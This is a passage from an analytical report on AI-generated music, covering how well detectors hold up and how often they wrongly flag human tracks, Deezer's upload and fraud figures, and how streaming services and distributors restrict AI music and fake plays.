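| Suno v2 | No | 99.9% | 78% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.8% | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the two detectors were trained on different human music. Still, both were perfect on the versions in their training data, and each had trouble with a different version that was missing from it.

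### New generators

A detector that scores well on music from Suno v3.5 may score badly on music from the later v5. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) tested the released version of the detector SpecTTTra on both. Its F1 score, which combines the share of AI tracks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.965 on v3.5 and 0.360 on v5.

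Afchar and colleagues had already found that their classifier, when trained on one decoder, usually recognised other quality settings of that decoder but caught almost nothing from a different family. It had learned to detect particular marks and classified everything else as human. Further training on the new decoder restored high accuracy, and the researchers compare this retraining to updating antivirus software.

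Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results in a much larger test. They compared 11 detectors on their benchmark of 361,166 tracks, which covers ten generators. After training on all ten, the best detectors scored 99.5% to 99.8%, averaging their accuracy on human music and on AI music. The researchers then left one generator at a time out of the training and tested the detectors on its songs. Several of the best still exceeded 95% on many of the omitted generators.

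But a generator missing from the training data can still resemble the ones in it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detectors coped because some generators had been trained on the same music catalogues. The Fourier paper points to another explanation, since it found that the marks depend on the decoder's layers rather than on the training music. MusicGen and MAGNeT, two of the ten generators, both use Encodec-type decoders, so a detector trained on one has probably learned much of what it needs to detect the other. A generator with a newly designed decoder would be a harder test.

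In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) ran four detectors on 579 tracks, excluding sources that two of them had used in training. SpecTTTra did worse than chance. Given a random AI track and a random human track, it rated the AI track more likely to be AI only 30% of the time. The public research code for Deezer's peak detector caught 97% of the Suno songs but only 33% of those in another collection of AI music. Oh's own detector, ArtifactNet, did best, catching 86.5% overall.

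Detectors therefore need regular updates. *IncrementDET* (2026) treats this as normal and adds generators to a detector in the order they were released. It covers nine, released between June 2023 and October 2025, or about one every three months. Updating can take little computing power, since Dugelay and colleagues trained their detector in under five minutes on a consumer graphics card. It is harder to get enough songs from a new generator before its users have uploaded thousands. Deezer says its commercial system has made "significant progress" on generators it has not trained on, but has not given a score.

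### Altered audio

Uploaders often edit or convert a file after generating it, for ordinary reasons, which can damage the marks that detectors look for. Afchar and colleagues tested several changes that amateurs commonly make. One of them cut the detection rate for Encodec and DAC from more than 99% to between 1% and 3%. The classifier still identified 99.4% of human tracks correctly after the same change.

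Some detectors handle edited audio better than others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Deezer's published method missed 5% of AI tracks after the least harmful edit and 94% after the most harmful. ResNet18+Spec, a neural network that examines the whole spectrum over time, never missed more than about 11%. A service could run two detectors with different weaknesses, but if either one could flag a track, the service would get the false positives of both.

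Dugelay and colleagues, including two Deezer researchers, designed a detector to withstand one common type of alteration. On altered Suno v5 songs, it had an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the older peak method, even when both were trained on altered songs. The new detector was much less reliable on a related type of edit, and the researchers did not test several other common changes.

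Detection is harder still on television and radio, where music is often brief and played under speech. Detectors have had F1 scores below 0.6 in that setting, and *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes robust detection there as unresolved.

The opposite danger is that a detector learns to treat editing itself as a sign of AI. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) addresses this by including edited versions of existing songs among the examples a detector must learn not to flag.

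### Tracks that are partly AI

Most detectors can only label a song as human or AI, and neither label is accurate for a song that combines the two. A musician might, for example, sing over an AI backing track or add an AI voice to a band's recording.

Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) tested a binary detector on such tracks in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*. They took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment, ran one or the other through Encodec, and mixed the two back together. The detector correctly classified every song that was entirely original or entirely processed. At normal volume, it flagged 99% of the songs with processed accompaniment but only 55% of those with processed vocals.

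The imbalance probably arises because the detector examines high frequencies, where drums and cymbals usually dominate. The detector also flagged more songs when the artificial vocals were louder, from 12% with the vocals much quieter to 89% with them much louder.

Separating the vocals from the accompaniment before running the detector worked badly because the separation software spread the marks across both parts. When only the accompaniment was artificial, the detector wrongly flagged the real vocals 95% of the time. The researchers got better results by leaving the mix intact and comparing the detector's score with the loudness of each part from moment to moment.

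Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, instead estimate the AI share of a mix:

AI share = sound energy of the AI parts / sound energy of all the parts

The researchers made 21,212 mixes from 240 songs, and their model's estimates of the AI share were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points. An error of that size would put a track that is 40% AI at about 32% or 48%.

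They also tested an ordinary binary detector on the mixes. Its typical score stayed near 5% until AI parts made up half of the mix's energy, then climbed to about 97% once they exceeded 90%. A score of 50% from such a detector therefore doesn't mean a machine made half the song.

Both studies used human recordings that had passed through a decoder, so their methods still need testing on parts that a generator composed. Energy is also a poor measure of creative contribution, since a quiet AI voice might carry the whole melody and a loud AI drum loop might be the least important part of the song. A distributor that bans "AI music" has to decide which of these uses the ban covers before any detector can help.

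### When the detector flags a human

The most important figure for a detector is its false positive rate, the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags as AI. A musician may lose a release because of a false flag, while a missed AI track leaves the situation unchanged. Deezer advertises 99.8% accuracy, which Deezer (2026) explains as missing two of every 1,000 AI tracks. This figure does not measure errors on human-made tracks. For those, Deezer's sales page *Detect AI music* claims a false positive rate below 0.01%.

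The difference between a false positive rate of 1% and one of 0.01% is large at the scale of a streaming service. In June 2026 Deezer reported receiving almost 75,000 AI tracks a day, about 44% of all uploads, which implies a total of around 170,000 tracks, including about 95,000 that were not AI. A 1% rate would mislabel about 950 of those 95,000 every day, and a 0.01% rate about ten. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) later reported a peak of 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of uploads, but using those figures barely changes the result.

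Independent tests of Deezer's published method have found much higher rates than the company claims for its product:

| Test | Human music | False positive rate | Errors a day among 95,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's claim for its product | Not stated | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 10 |
| *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* | From the same archive as the training data | 0.13% | About 120 |
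| Oh, public code | About 100 tracks from that archive | 2% | 1,900 |
| Liu and colleagues, published method | 8,672 tracks from an archive not used in training | 5.6% | 5,300 |
| Oh, public code | 38 tracks chosen to be difficult | 21% | 20,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, since it represents only eight mistakes and few uploads would be as difficult as those tracks. Oh also points out that Deezer runs a different detector from the public code. The independent results therefore don't disprove the company's claim, but they show how much the rate depends on the music.

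Liu and colleagues' human tracks were all added to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before today's generators, so any track flagged as AI was a false positive. Deezer's method produced the fewest. The next best detector wrongly flagged 20% of the tracks, and most of the others flagged more than 40%, including some detectors that had been over 99% accurate on familiar music. They had probably learned what the human tracks in their training data sounded like and classified unfamiliar human music as AI. Afchar and colleagues designed their artificial twins to prevent this kind of mistake.

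Oh's detector wrongly flagged only 2.9% of the human tracks it scored, but it failed to score 17 other tracks, all of them human. Counting those failures as mistakes would raise the rate to 13.5%.

To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%, as it claims, Deezer would need to test about 30,000 human-made tracks without a single false positive. The tracks would have to include old recordings, home recordings and unusual genres, and Deezer would need to know independently that humans had made them.

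The damage from false positives also depends on how common AI music is. At Deezer, so many uploads are AI that even with a 1% false positive rate, only about one flagged track in 80 would be human. At a distributor where 5% of uploads are AI, the same detector would flag a human track nearly one time in six. Scanning old music could be worse, because in a catalogue of 100 million human tracks, even a 0.01% rate would produce 10,000 false accusations.

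Some musicians say distributors have wrongly suspected them of using AI. In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the American metalcore band Zao had used generative AI on a new EP. The band, a customer for more than ten years, published its recording sessions to prove it had not, but 凤凰网 reports that the band could not at first reach a person who could explain the decision. TuneCore also flagged a song by the Jamaican dancehall artist Papa Michigan, who then showed the studio and the musicians on social media, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026).

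Boisvert (2026) argues in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that detectors do more harm than good. The individual cases cannot establish that, because nobody has published how many human tracks passed TuneCore's checks. They are also weak evidence about Deezer's detector, because TuneCore's parent company, Believe, has its own. If Deezer's claimed false-positive rate is right, the company flags thousands of AI tracks for each human one. If the rate were 5.6%, it would wrongly flag thousands of human recordings a day, and Boisvert's conclusion would be much easier to defend.

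In *Human Enough?*, King (2026) warns that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict, even when a track scores "93% human". Dugelay and colleagues also advise against automatic enforcement based on a score alone. They prefer detectors whose workings people can inspect, because a musician could then contest a specific set of peaks rather than a bare percentage.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and disclosure

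The company that generates a track could mark its origin by adding a watermark, a faint pattern in the sound that software can read and listeners don't notice. Without a watermark, a detector has to infer where the track came from.

A watermark can have a far lower false positive rate than a detector, because its designer can choose a pattern that human recordings are very unlikely to contain. If the pattern encodes 40 yes-or-no values and an unmarked recording produces random ones, all 40 will match by chance about once in a trillion tries. Compression can damage the pattern, so real systems have to tolerate some mismatches, which would raise their false positive rates.

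Watermarks only work if the generator adds them. Several of the generators on *IncrementDET*'s list have public code that anyone can change, so a service could not assume that a track without a watermark was human-made. Afchar and colleagues think watermarks could stop most ordinary users from passing off AI songs as human-made, but call the technique "far from flawless".

Companies could also register a fingerprint, or compact summary, of every song their generators produce, and streaming services could compare new uploads with the registry. This doesn't change the audio, and a match could identify the company and perhaps the customer. Like watermarking, though, it covers only the companies that take part. It could also lead to false accusations. If a musician uploads a demo to a generator and asks for small changes, the registry may end up containing something very close to the musician's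 own recording.

The simplest alternative is to ask the uploader. Here is how the four methods compare:

| Method | Who has to cooperate | What it misses | How it could wrong a musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-audio detector | Nobody | New generators, some altered or mixed tracks | Unfamiliar human music looks like AI |
| Watermark | The generator | Generators that don't add one, damaged patterns | A chance match, or a small AI edit that marks the whole track |
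| Registered fingerprint | The generator | Unregistered songs, heavily changed ones | A human recording resembles a registered AI version |
| Disclosure | The uploader | Anyone who lies | A mistake on the form |

Disclosure handles mixed tracks best, because the musician knows which parts are machine-made and can say so. It is nearly useless against someone like Smith, because a fraudster with 200,000 AI songs has a strong incentive to label them as human-made.

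Disclosure works better when a detector checks it. A distributor could accept most declarations and ask for evidence only when a detector's result contradicted them. A band like Zao could then provide its recording sessions before losing a release date. That evidence may become less convincing. Rigaud and colleagues note that modern AI services can already generate the individual layers of a song, so separate vocal, bass and drum tracks no longer prove that anyone played them.

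## 2025 to 2026: what the upload figures show

Deezer has run its detector on new uploads since January 2025 and has published results every few months. The results cover fully AI-generated tracks and usually exclude songs that are partly AI (Deezer, 2026).

Here are the company's figures, along with the number of other tracks they imply:

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
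|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 (peak) | 90,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

Total uploads rose from about 100,000 a day to about 180,000, and nearly all of the increase was AI music. The September dip in uploads of other music may come from rounding, since Deezer (2025) gave the number of AI tracks only as "over 30,000".

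A better detector could also raise the AI count by catching tracks it used to miss, but that would only move tracks from the last column to the first. It wouldn't change the total, so it can't explain growth of 80%.

Growth in AI music uploads to Deezer may have slowed since April 2025, when the company saw "no sign of it slowing down" (Deezer, 2025). Deezer (2026) reported about 90,000 AI tracks a day in June 2026, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement from October, gave almost the same number. But Deezer often repeats background figures in later announcements, so the October number may be old.

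The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported that AI music made up half of uploads for the whole of June. Deezer says in its notes that the share passes 50% "on peak days", so the average for the month may have been slightly lower.

Deezer's running totals are higher than its daily figures imply. The company detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and a cumulative 42 million by the end of August 2026, which leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026. Even 90,000 a day over those months would come to only 22 million. Deezer may have scanned older music as well as new uploads, but it has not explained the difference in its announcements.

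### How much people play AI music

AI music gets a far smaller share of plays than of uploads. In June 2025 Deezer (2025) put it at about 0.5% of plays and said that up to 70% of those were fraudulent. In January 2026 Deezer raised AI music's share of plays to between 1% and 3%, and said that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks had been fraudulent in 2025, "depending on the month". The company was still giving both figures in October 2026.

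The 85% is therefore the figure for the worst month, and the average for the year must have been lower. In its April 2026 announcement, Deezer omits the "up to" at one point, stating that 85% of these plays were fraudulent, and further down still gives the old figure of 70%.

Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of plays also exaggerates how unpopular it is, because uploads are all new tracks, while plays are spread across the whole catalogue. A fairer comparison uses AI music's share of that catalogue. Deezer had removed 26 million tracks by March 2024, about 13% of the total, which implies that it had roughly 200 million. If it now has between 200 million and 300 million, the 42 million AI tracks it has detected would make up 14% to 21% of the catalogue but still get at most 3% of plays.

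If 85% of the plays of AI tracks are fake, the real ones make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. That share is small partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. This reduces human listening but doesn't affect bots, which play whatever their operator chooses.

The same policy raises the fraudulent share of plays without any increase in fraud. Suppose 85 of 100 plays of AI tracks are fake and 15 are real. If recommendations would have doubled the real plays to 30, the fake share would have been 74% (85 of 115).

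### Most fake plays are on other music

Together with Deezer's figure of 8% for fraud across all plays in 2025, these numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the fraud involves AI music. If a is AI music's share of all plays, f is the fake share of those plays, and F is the fake share of all plays, then:

AI music's share of the fraud = a × f / F

AI-generated music would have accounted for between about 11% (1% × 85% / 8%) and 32% (3% × 85% / 8%) of the fake plays that Deezer detected. The remaining 68% to 89% would have been on other music.

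Since 85% is a maximum, here is the same calculation with lower values:

| Fake share of AI plays | AI music gets 1% of plays | 2% of plays | 3% of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 70% | 9% | 18% | 26% |
| 85% | 11% | 21% | 32% |

None of these comes close to half. Even if every play of AI music were fake, those plays, at 3% of the total, would make up only 37.5% of the fraud. The "up to" makes the exact share uncertain, but most fake plays are still on other music.

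The 8% covers the whole of 2025, but Deezer has not said what period the range of 1% to 3% covers, so the two may not be comparable. The mid-2025 figures of 0.5% and 70% would put AI music's share of the fraud at only about 4%. All of these figures also depend on what Deezer detected. Someone running a bot scheme has a good reason to edit AI songs until the detector misses them, and fake plays of those songs would then count as fraud on other music.

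On Deezer's figures, plays of AI tracks were 12 to 15 times as likely to be fake as plays of other music, of which about 6% to 7% were fake. But other music gets at least 97% of all plays, so it still accounts for most of the fake ones. If Deezer deleted every AI track, it would remove at most about a third of the fake plays it detects, and some operators would point their bots at other songs.

### Fraudulent plays and fraudulent songs

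News reports often present Deezer's figure for plays as a figure for songs. Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, wrote that Deezer had stopped paying for 85% of the AI tracks on its service. Deezer had stopped paying for up to 85% of the plays of those tracks. The Next Web wrote in its headline that most of the AI music uploaded to Deezer "is fraud", but gave the 85% figure correctly in the article.

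The share of plays that are fake can be very different from the share of songs with fake plays. For example, if 84 out of 100 AI songs have no plays, 15 have one real play each, and one has 85 plays from bots, then 85% of the plays are fake, but only 1% of the songs have any fake plays.

Deezer says that most of the AI tracks it receives are never streamed. AppleMagazine, citing Billboard, says that 65% of the AI songs on Apple Music have never been played. If that is right, at most 35% of them can have had fake plays there.

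Deezer nevertheless says it is "evident" that the primary purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about plays. An unplayed song could belong to a fraudster who hasn't started using it yet or who runs bots only on other services, or to a hobbyist who made 20 songs in an afternoon and sent them to every service a distributor offers. A bot operator can easily play every track in a catalogue, as Smith's accounts did, so an unplayed song seems more likely to belong to a hobbyist. To settle the question, Deezer would have to publish how many AI tracks, or how many of their uploaders, have fake plays.

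### Other services

Deezer is small, but it probably receives much the same new music as its larger competitors, because distributors send most releases to many services at once. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer are now fully AI-generated* compared Deezer's total of about 107,000 tracks a day in September 2025 with Luminate's count, from earlier that year, of about 99,000 new recordings a day across the industry.

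Apple's figures are similar to Deezer's. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* describes an April 2026 interview with Oliver Schusser, the vice president in charge of Apple Music. He said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but made up less than 0.5% of usage. Deezer's figures that month were 44% of uploads and 1% to 3% of plays. Apple uses its own detector, so its upload figure is independent of Deezer's.

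Apple Music and Deezer differ much more on fraud. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, Apple says manipulation affects less than 0.5% of plays, compared with 8% at Deezer. Apple Music has no free version, which makes bot accounts more expensive, but Apple may also be detecting less fraud.

Deezer's split between AI music and other music may therefore not apply to Apple. If AI tracks and fake plays each made up 0.4% of plays on Apple Music, for example, AI music's share of the fraud there would equal the share of AI plays that were fake, whether that was 85% or 10%. Apple has said that it removes an AI song when most of its plays come from manipulation, but it hasn't said how often this happens.

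Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports that Spotify has deleted more than 75 million tracks and stopped recommending at least 50 million others. Spotify calls the second group "slop and spam", and its targets include duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks, all of which people can produce without AI. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, treats all 50 million as AI music, which goes further than Spotify's description. Neither number measures the share of Spotify's uploads or plays that is AI music.

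### Who chooses to listen

Some people choose to play AI music, though many of them may not know it is AI-generated. The best evidence comes from customers who moved to Deezer from other services and brought their playlists with them. More than 53,000 people did so in October 2026, and Deezer found that nearly 57% of them had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. They had built these playlists elsewhere, so Deezer's restrictions on AI music had not affected what they saved.

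This sounds like far more demand than the share of plays would suggest, but the two are compatible. If a fraction x of all saved tracks is AI music and a person has n tracks, the chance of having at least one AI track is:

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

Deezer does not say how many tracks the newcomers had. If each had 500, AI songs would need to make up only 0.17% of saved tracks for 57% of newcomers to have at least one. That is within the 0.15% to 0.45% range for AI music's share of real plays on Deezer. The calculation treats every saved track as an independent draw. If a few enthusiasts had saved hundreds of AI songs, the AI share of saved tracks would be higher.

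The detector is also more likely to wrongly flag at least one track in a large playlist. At Deezer's claimed false positive rate of 0.01%, about 5% of people with 500 human-made tracks would have at least one wrongly flagged. At 0.13%, the rate Deezer's researchers measured for a simpler detector, almost half would. But many people save the same hits, and somebody would probably notice if Deezer labelled a famous song as AI. Even so, the reliability of the 57% figure depends on Deezer's claim about its false positives.

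When Ipsos repeated its survey for Deezer in 2026, 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. The respondents were not the same people as Deezer's users, so the survey doesn't show that any particular person was mistaken. But the gap between what respondents believed and what Deezer users had in their playlists is wide enough to suggest that many people save AI songs because they like them and never find out how they were made.

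Some AI songs may also be reaching the charts. Billboard evidently expects this, since it uses Deezer's detector to help identify AI-generated songs on its charts. A chart position is much better evidence of an audience than an upload is, although some people buy fake plays to get songs onto the charts.

Ipsos found that many people were curious about AI music but wary of it. In 2026, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% in 2025. The share who said they had never heard any fell by seven percentage points to 32%, which may partly reflect greater awareness. In Brazil, where attitudes are the most positive, 63% believed they had heard some, up from 46%. Attitudes in the United States became more negative, with 37% of Americans calling AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points in a year.

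Willingness to try AI music once is weak evidence of lasting demand, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out altogether. Deezer reported that 40% in the 2025 survey would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening. People can only do that if they know the track is AI-generated, so clear labelling could shrink the audience for AI music considerably.

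## 2023 to 2026: what platforms, distributors and music generators allow

Deezer labels fully AI-generated music and leaves it out of its recommendations, Spotify asks artists to disclose it, and Tidal announced a ban on it in November 2026. Distributors and music generator companies can also restrict AI music before it reaches any streaming service, and the record industry has been pressing both to do more.

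### The services' rules

Deezer bases its rules mainly on a track's origin. When its detector identifies a track as fully AI-generated, Deezer labels it, removes it from algorithmic recommendations and keeps it off editorial playlists. In October 2026 the company announced a setting that lets users filter out AI music.

Deezer still pays for AI tracks when real people play them. It withholds money only for plays it considers fraudulent, as it does with other music. Deezer calls its exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations "a first step" in stopping them from diluting the royalty pool, and says removing or demonetising them would need "careful consideration".

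Spotify focuses more on what uploaders do. In September 2025 it announced stronger enforcement against impersonation, a new spam filter and a way for artists to disclose AI use in a song's credits, according to The Needle Drop's *Spotify announces new AI safeguards, removes 75 million 'spammy' tracks*. MN2S's *Spotify Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks” Details Revealed* quotes the argument for using credits, which is that a single AI label would force songs into a "false binary". With credits, a singer who used AI only for the drums can say so.

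The credits depend on uploaders being honest, and honesty can lose them listeners, since many people say they would skip AI music. Someone running an invented band has even more to lose. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) describes the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose creators circulated AI-generated photos of its imaginary members as its plays grew rapidly.

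Spotify now puts a badge on the profiles of such AI personas. It told Fortune that artists use AI in many ways, but that it can make "a clear determination" about whether a profile represents a real person. That is easier than judging how a recording was made, since a musician can prove their identity with documents. The badge doesn't show whether AI was used in a particular song, as the credits can, so a real singer could release fully AI-generated songs under their own name without receiving one. A producer who uses a cartoon character as their public image could also look like an AI persona until somebody checked.

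Apple Music has its own AI detector but removes an AI song only when most of its plays come from manipulation. Apple's *Measuring Impact* defines manipulation by the methods people use to raise play counts, such as bots and fake accounts, so the definition applies equally to human-made music. Apple Music's listeners rarely play AI music so far, but Barmack (2026) writes in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that the platforms are betting this may not last.

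Tidal has gone furthest by banning music made entirely by AI. Hawkins (2026), in *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music*, reports that almost half of the music submitted to the service over three months was of this kind. This is close to Deezer's mid-year figure. Grace L. (2026), in *AI-Generated Music*, asks whether Spotify and Apple will follow Tidal.

Here is how the three services with the most distinct policies treat a fully AI-generated track:

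| Service | Allowed? | Labelled? | Recommended? | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes | Yes, using Deezer's detector | No | Yes, for real plays |
| Spotify | Yes, except spam and unauthorised imitations | If the artist discloses it, with a badge for AI personas | Yes, except what Spotify considers slop or spam | Yes, for real plays once the track passes the threshold |
| Tidal | No | – | – | – |

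### What Spotify's 75 million tracks were

Along with its new policies, Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in 12 months. It mentioned the explosion of AI tools in the same sentence but did not say how many of the tracks were AI-generated. The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million ‘Spam’ Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* reported that all of them were, probably because of that mention. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* kept to Spotify's wording.

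Spotify also removed far too many tracks for them all to be new AI music. Deezer was receiving 30,000 AI tracks a day in September 2025, and even a full year at that rate would come to only 11 million, or about 15% of the tracks Spotify removed.

Deezer's detector may have missed some AI tracks, but Deezer received only about 107,000 new tracks a day in total, including human-made ones. At that rate, it would receive 39 million in a year. If Spotify receives roughly the same music, its count of deleted tracks must include many older tracks, or duplicates and rejected uploads that never reached Deezer.

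The 75 million is not a count of fraudulent tracks either, because duplicates, mass uploads and very short tracks can break Spotify's spam rules without receiving any fake plays.

### Judging the music or the uploader

Services that restrict AI music can act before anyone plays it, because a detector needs only the sound file. Evidence of fake plays takes time to accumulate, and Smith collected royalties for years in the meantime. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, has also said that the company's policy makes it "harder for fraudsters to game the system".

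Removing AI tracks from recommendations does little to stop bots. Banning the tracks is a more serious obstacle, because it could take away an operator's supply of cheap songs.

How serious depends on the detector. If each AI song costs c and the service blocks a fraction d of them, the operator's cost for each song that gets through is:

c / (1 − d)

Smith paid at most $2 per song at his contract's minimum fee, and may have earned about $60 from each. If the service had blocked 90% of his songs, each one that got through would have cost him up to $20, leaving a profit of about $40 on that estimate. The service would have had to block about 97% of them to eliminate his profit, or 99.7% if each song had cost him 20 cents.

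Deezer claims to catch 99.8% of AI tracks, which would be enough in both cases. Detectors do much worse when someone has altered the audio or used an unfamiliar generator. But a distributor would probably close an account long before rejecting thousands of songs from the same customer, so a less accurate detector could still be a strong deterrent.

Even a perfect ban on AI tracks would not stop most fake plays, because they are on other music. This is the main weakness of judging tracks by their origin.

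A ban would also do little for honest musicians' income, at least for now. Real plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all plays on Deezer. If they disappeared and the money went to everyone else, a musician earning $10,000 a year would gain between $15 and $45. The gain would be larger on a service that recommends AI music and smaller on one where people rarely play it.

This small gain has to be weighed against the income a ban takes from people who used AI openly and found an audience. A ban also requires someone to decide how much AI is too much. Tidal's ban covers fully AI-generated music, so a musician could presumably avoid it by adding a real vocal. A fraudster could do the same, but would have to record hundreds of thousands of vocals, which would bring back much of the cost that AI had removed.

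Rules about conduct target the fraud more directly. A service can refuse to pay for fake plays regardless of who or what composed the song, and honest musicians who use AI lose nothing. But these rules don't help listeners who want to avoid AI music, and they work slowly against someone who keeps the plays on each song low. They also lead to mistakes. A label that delivers 5,000 old recordings at once has made a mass upload, and a composer of short piano pieces may look like someone abusing short tracks.

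The table compares how each approach would handle four tracks if all the detectors worked:

| Track | Ban on fully AI music | Deezer's rules | Rules about conduct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made song played by bots | Unaffected | Fake plays unpaid | Fake plays unpaid |
| Fully AI-generated song played by bots | Removed | Labelled, not recommended, fake plays unpaid | Fake plays unpaid |
| Fully AI-generated song with real fans | Removed | Labelled, not recommended, paid | Paid like other music |
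| Human-made backing with an unauthorised AI copy of a star's voice | Unaffected | No label, as the song is only partly AI | Removed |

The ban doesn't affect the first and last tracks, which most clearly take money or attention from someone else. A service could add a ban to its conduct rules, but it shouldn't expect the ban to replace them.

An AI detector can also provide evidence that an uploader has lied. Suppose an uploader says that 1,000 songs are human-made and the detector flags 900. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag only about ten if the claim were true. The 900 flags are a strong reason to investigate, though not quite proof, because a detector that misjudges one recording by an unusual musician may misjudge nearly all of that musician's recordings.

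The record industry's rules for official charts combine both approaches. IFPI tells the charts to exclude a recording developed with generative AI if there is reason to believe that it fails any of three tests:

- The AI services used were authorised and lawful.
- The recording is "substantially human made".
- It raises no concerns about manipulation.

A chart can be stricter than a streaming service, since a song excluded from the chart still earns royalties. But the word "substantially" will be hard to apply to songs that mix human and AI parts.

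The lawfulness test also considers whether the music generator is licensed, which has little to do with listeners or fraud. A song from an unlicensed generator would not qualify even if it sounded the same as one from a licensed generator and had an equally real audience.

### Imitating real artists

Someone who imitates a popular artist may not need bots, because fans may play the song thinking it is the artist's. If 100,000 fans play a fake new single once each, it earns the imitator about $300 at 0.3 cents a play. Checks for artificial streams would not flag those plays, because real people chose to listen.

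AI-audio detectors are also weak against voice imitation. An imitator may put a cloned voice over an ordinary backing track, and the detector that Rigaud and colleagues tested often missed artificial vocals. Even a perfect detector could not show whether the singer had agreed to the cloning, as artists who want to license their voices may do, and it would not catch a human impressionist who misleads fans without using AI.

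Spotify's policy covers "unauthorized vocal impersonations", according to The Needle Drop's summary, and explains how the company handles claims about them. A process that starts with a claim works best for stars, whose fans and labels notice a fake quickly, but an artist with a few hundred listeners may not find out until the royalty statement arrives, or may never find out.

Another kind of impersonation puts a stranger's song on a real artist's page, which can happen because uploaders type in the artist's name themselves when they submit a track. Spotify has been working with the distributors CD Baby and DistroKid to test ways to prevent this. Distributors can help by asking customers, before delivering a track, to prove that they are the artist.

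Distributors can't reject a name just because it is already in use, since unrelated musicians often share one. Music Business Worldwide reports that Universal Music wants services and distributors to verify names and likenesses and to certify the "chain-of-custody" of recordings, which presumably means documenting who controlled the rights at each step. Certification would make impersonation harder, but a musician who records at home and has no label may have little proof besides the project files.

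The Velvet Sundown would probably have passed these checks. Its creators invented a band, so there was no real artist to complain.

### What distributors can check

A distributor deals directly with the artists who upload music, so it can check their identities, limit the number of uploads, charge for each one and screen the files. These measures cost money or inconvenience artists, and an artist who dislikes one distributor's rules can move to another.

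DistroKid is the most important distributor because of its size. It says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, for more than four million artists (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). If it also accounts for about 40% of Deezer's uploads, it was delivering about 72,000 tracks a day to Deezer in June 2026.

The company could probably afford a quick listen to every upload, although Boles argues that one this large can't check them all by hand. Playing 30 seconds of each track would take 600 hours a day, or 75 people working eight-hour shifts. The bigger problem is that the listeners wouldn't learn much, because most people in Deezer's survey could not identify the AI songs, and nobody can hear whether a track will later receive fake plays.

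DistroKid charges a flat fee, so extra uploads bring it no extra revenue, and it argues that it therefore has no reason to welcome people who upload in bulk. The flat fee also lets uploaders add songs at no extra charge. At a fee of $25 a year, for example, someone who uploaded 10,000 songs would pay a quarter of a cent for each.

An upload limit would restrict mass uploading more directly than a fee for every track. At 72,000 tracks a day and four million artists, the average is about seven tracks per artist per year. A limit of 100 tracks a year per account would not affect most musicians, and labels with large catalogues could apply for more. An operator who wanted to release 200,000 songs in a year would need 2,000 accounts.

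The upload limit would work only with identity checks that make it difficult to open 2,000 accounts. Without them, an operator can open accounts for invented customers, as Smith did for invented listeners. With identity checks but no limit, one verified person can still upload everything. Both measures together wouldn't stop an operator with a few hundred songs and a stolen identity, but that operator would have to stream each song more times.

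Pressure on distributors can also make them remove too much. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, describes DistroKid "aggressively purging tracks" in October 2026, after Universal sued it, and reports complaints from artists who say they did nothing wrong. Nobody has published how many removals were mistakes.

Distributors still have an incentive to remove too much, though. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. An award of that size would cancel out the yearly fees of 6,000 customers paying $25 each, while losing an honest customer costs the distributor one fee. A distributor will therefore tend to remove a doubtful track first and investigate later, unless it also has to pay for wrongful removals.

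### The September 2026 agreement

IFPI's Streaming Integrity Initiative, which began on September 14, 2026, is an attempt to get distributors to adopt the same basic checks. Houghton lists 24 companies and organisations that support it:

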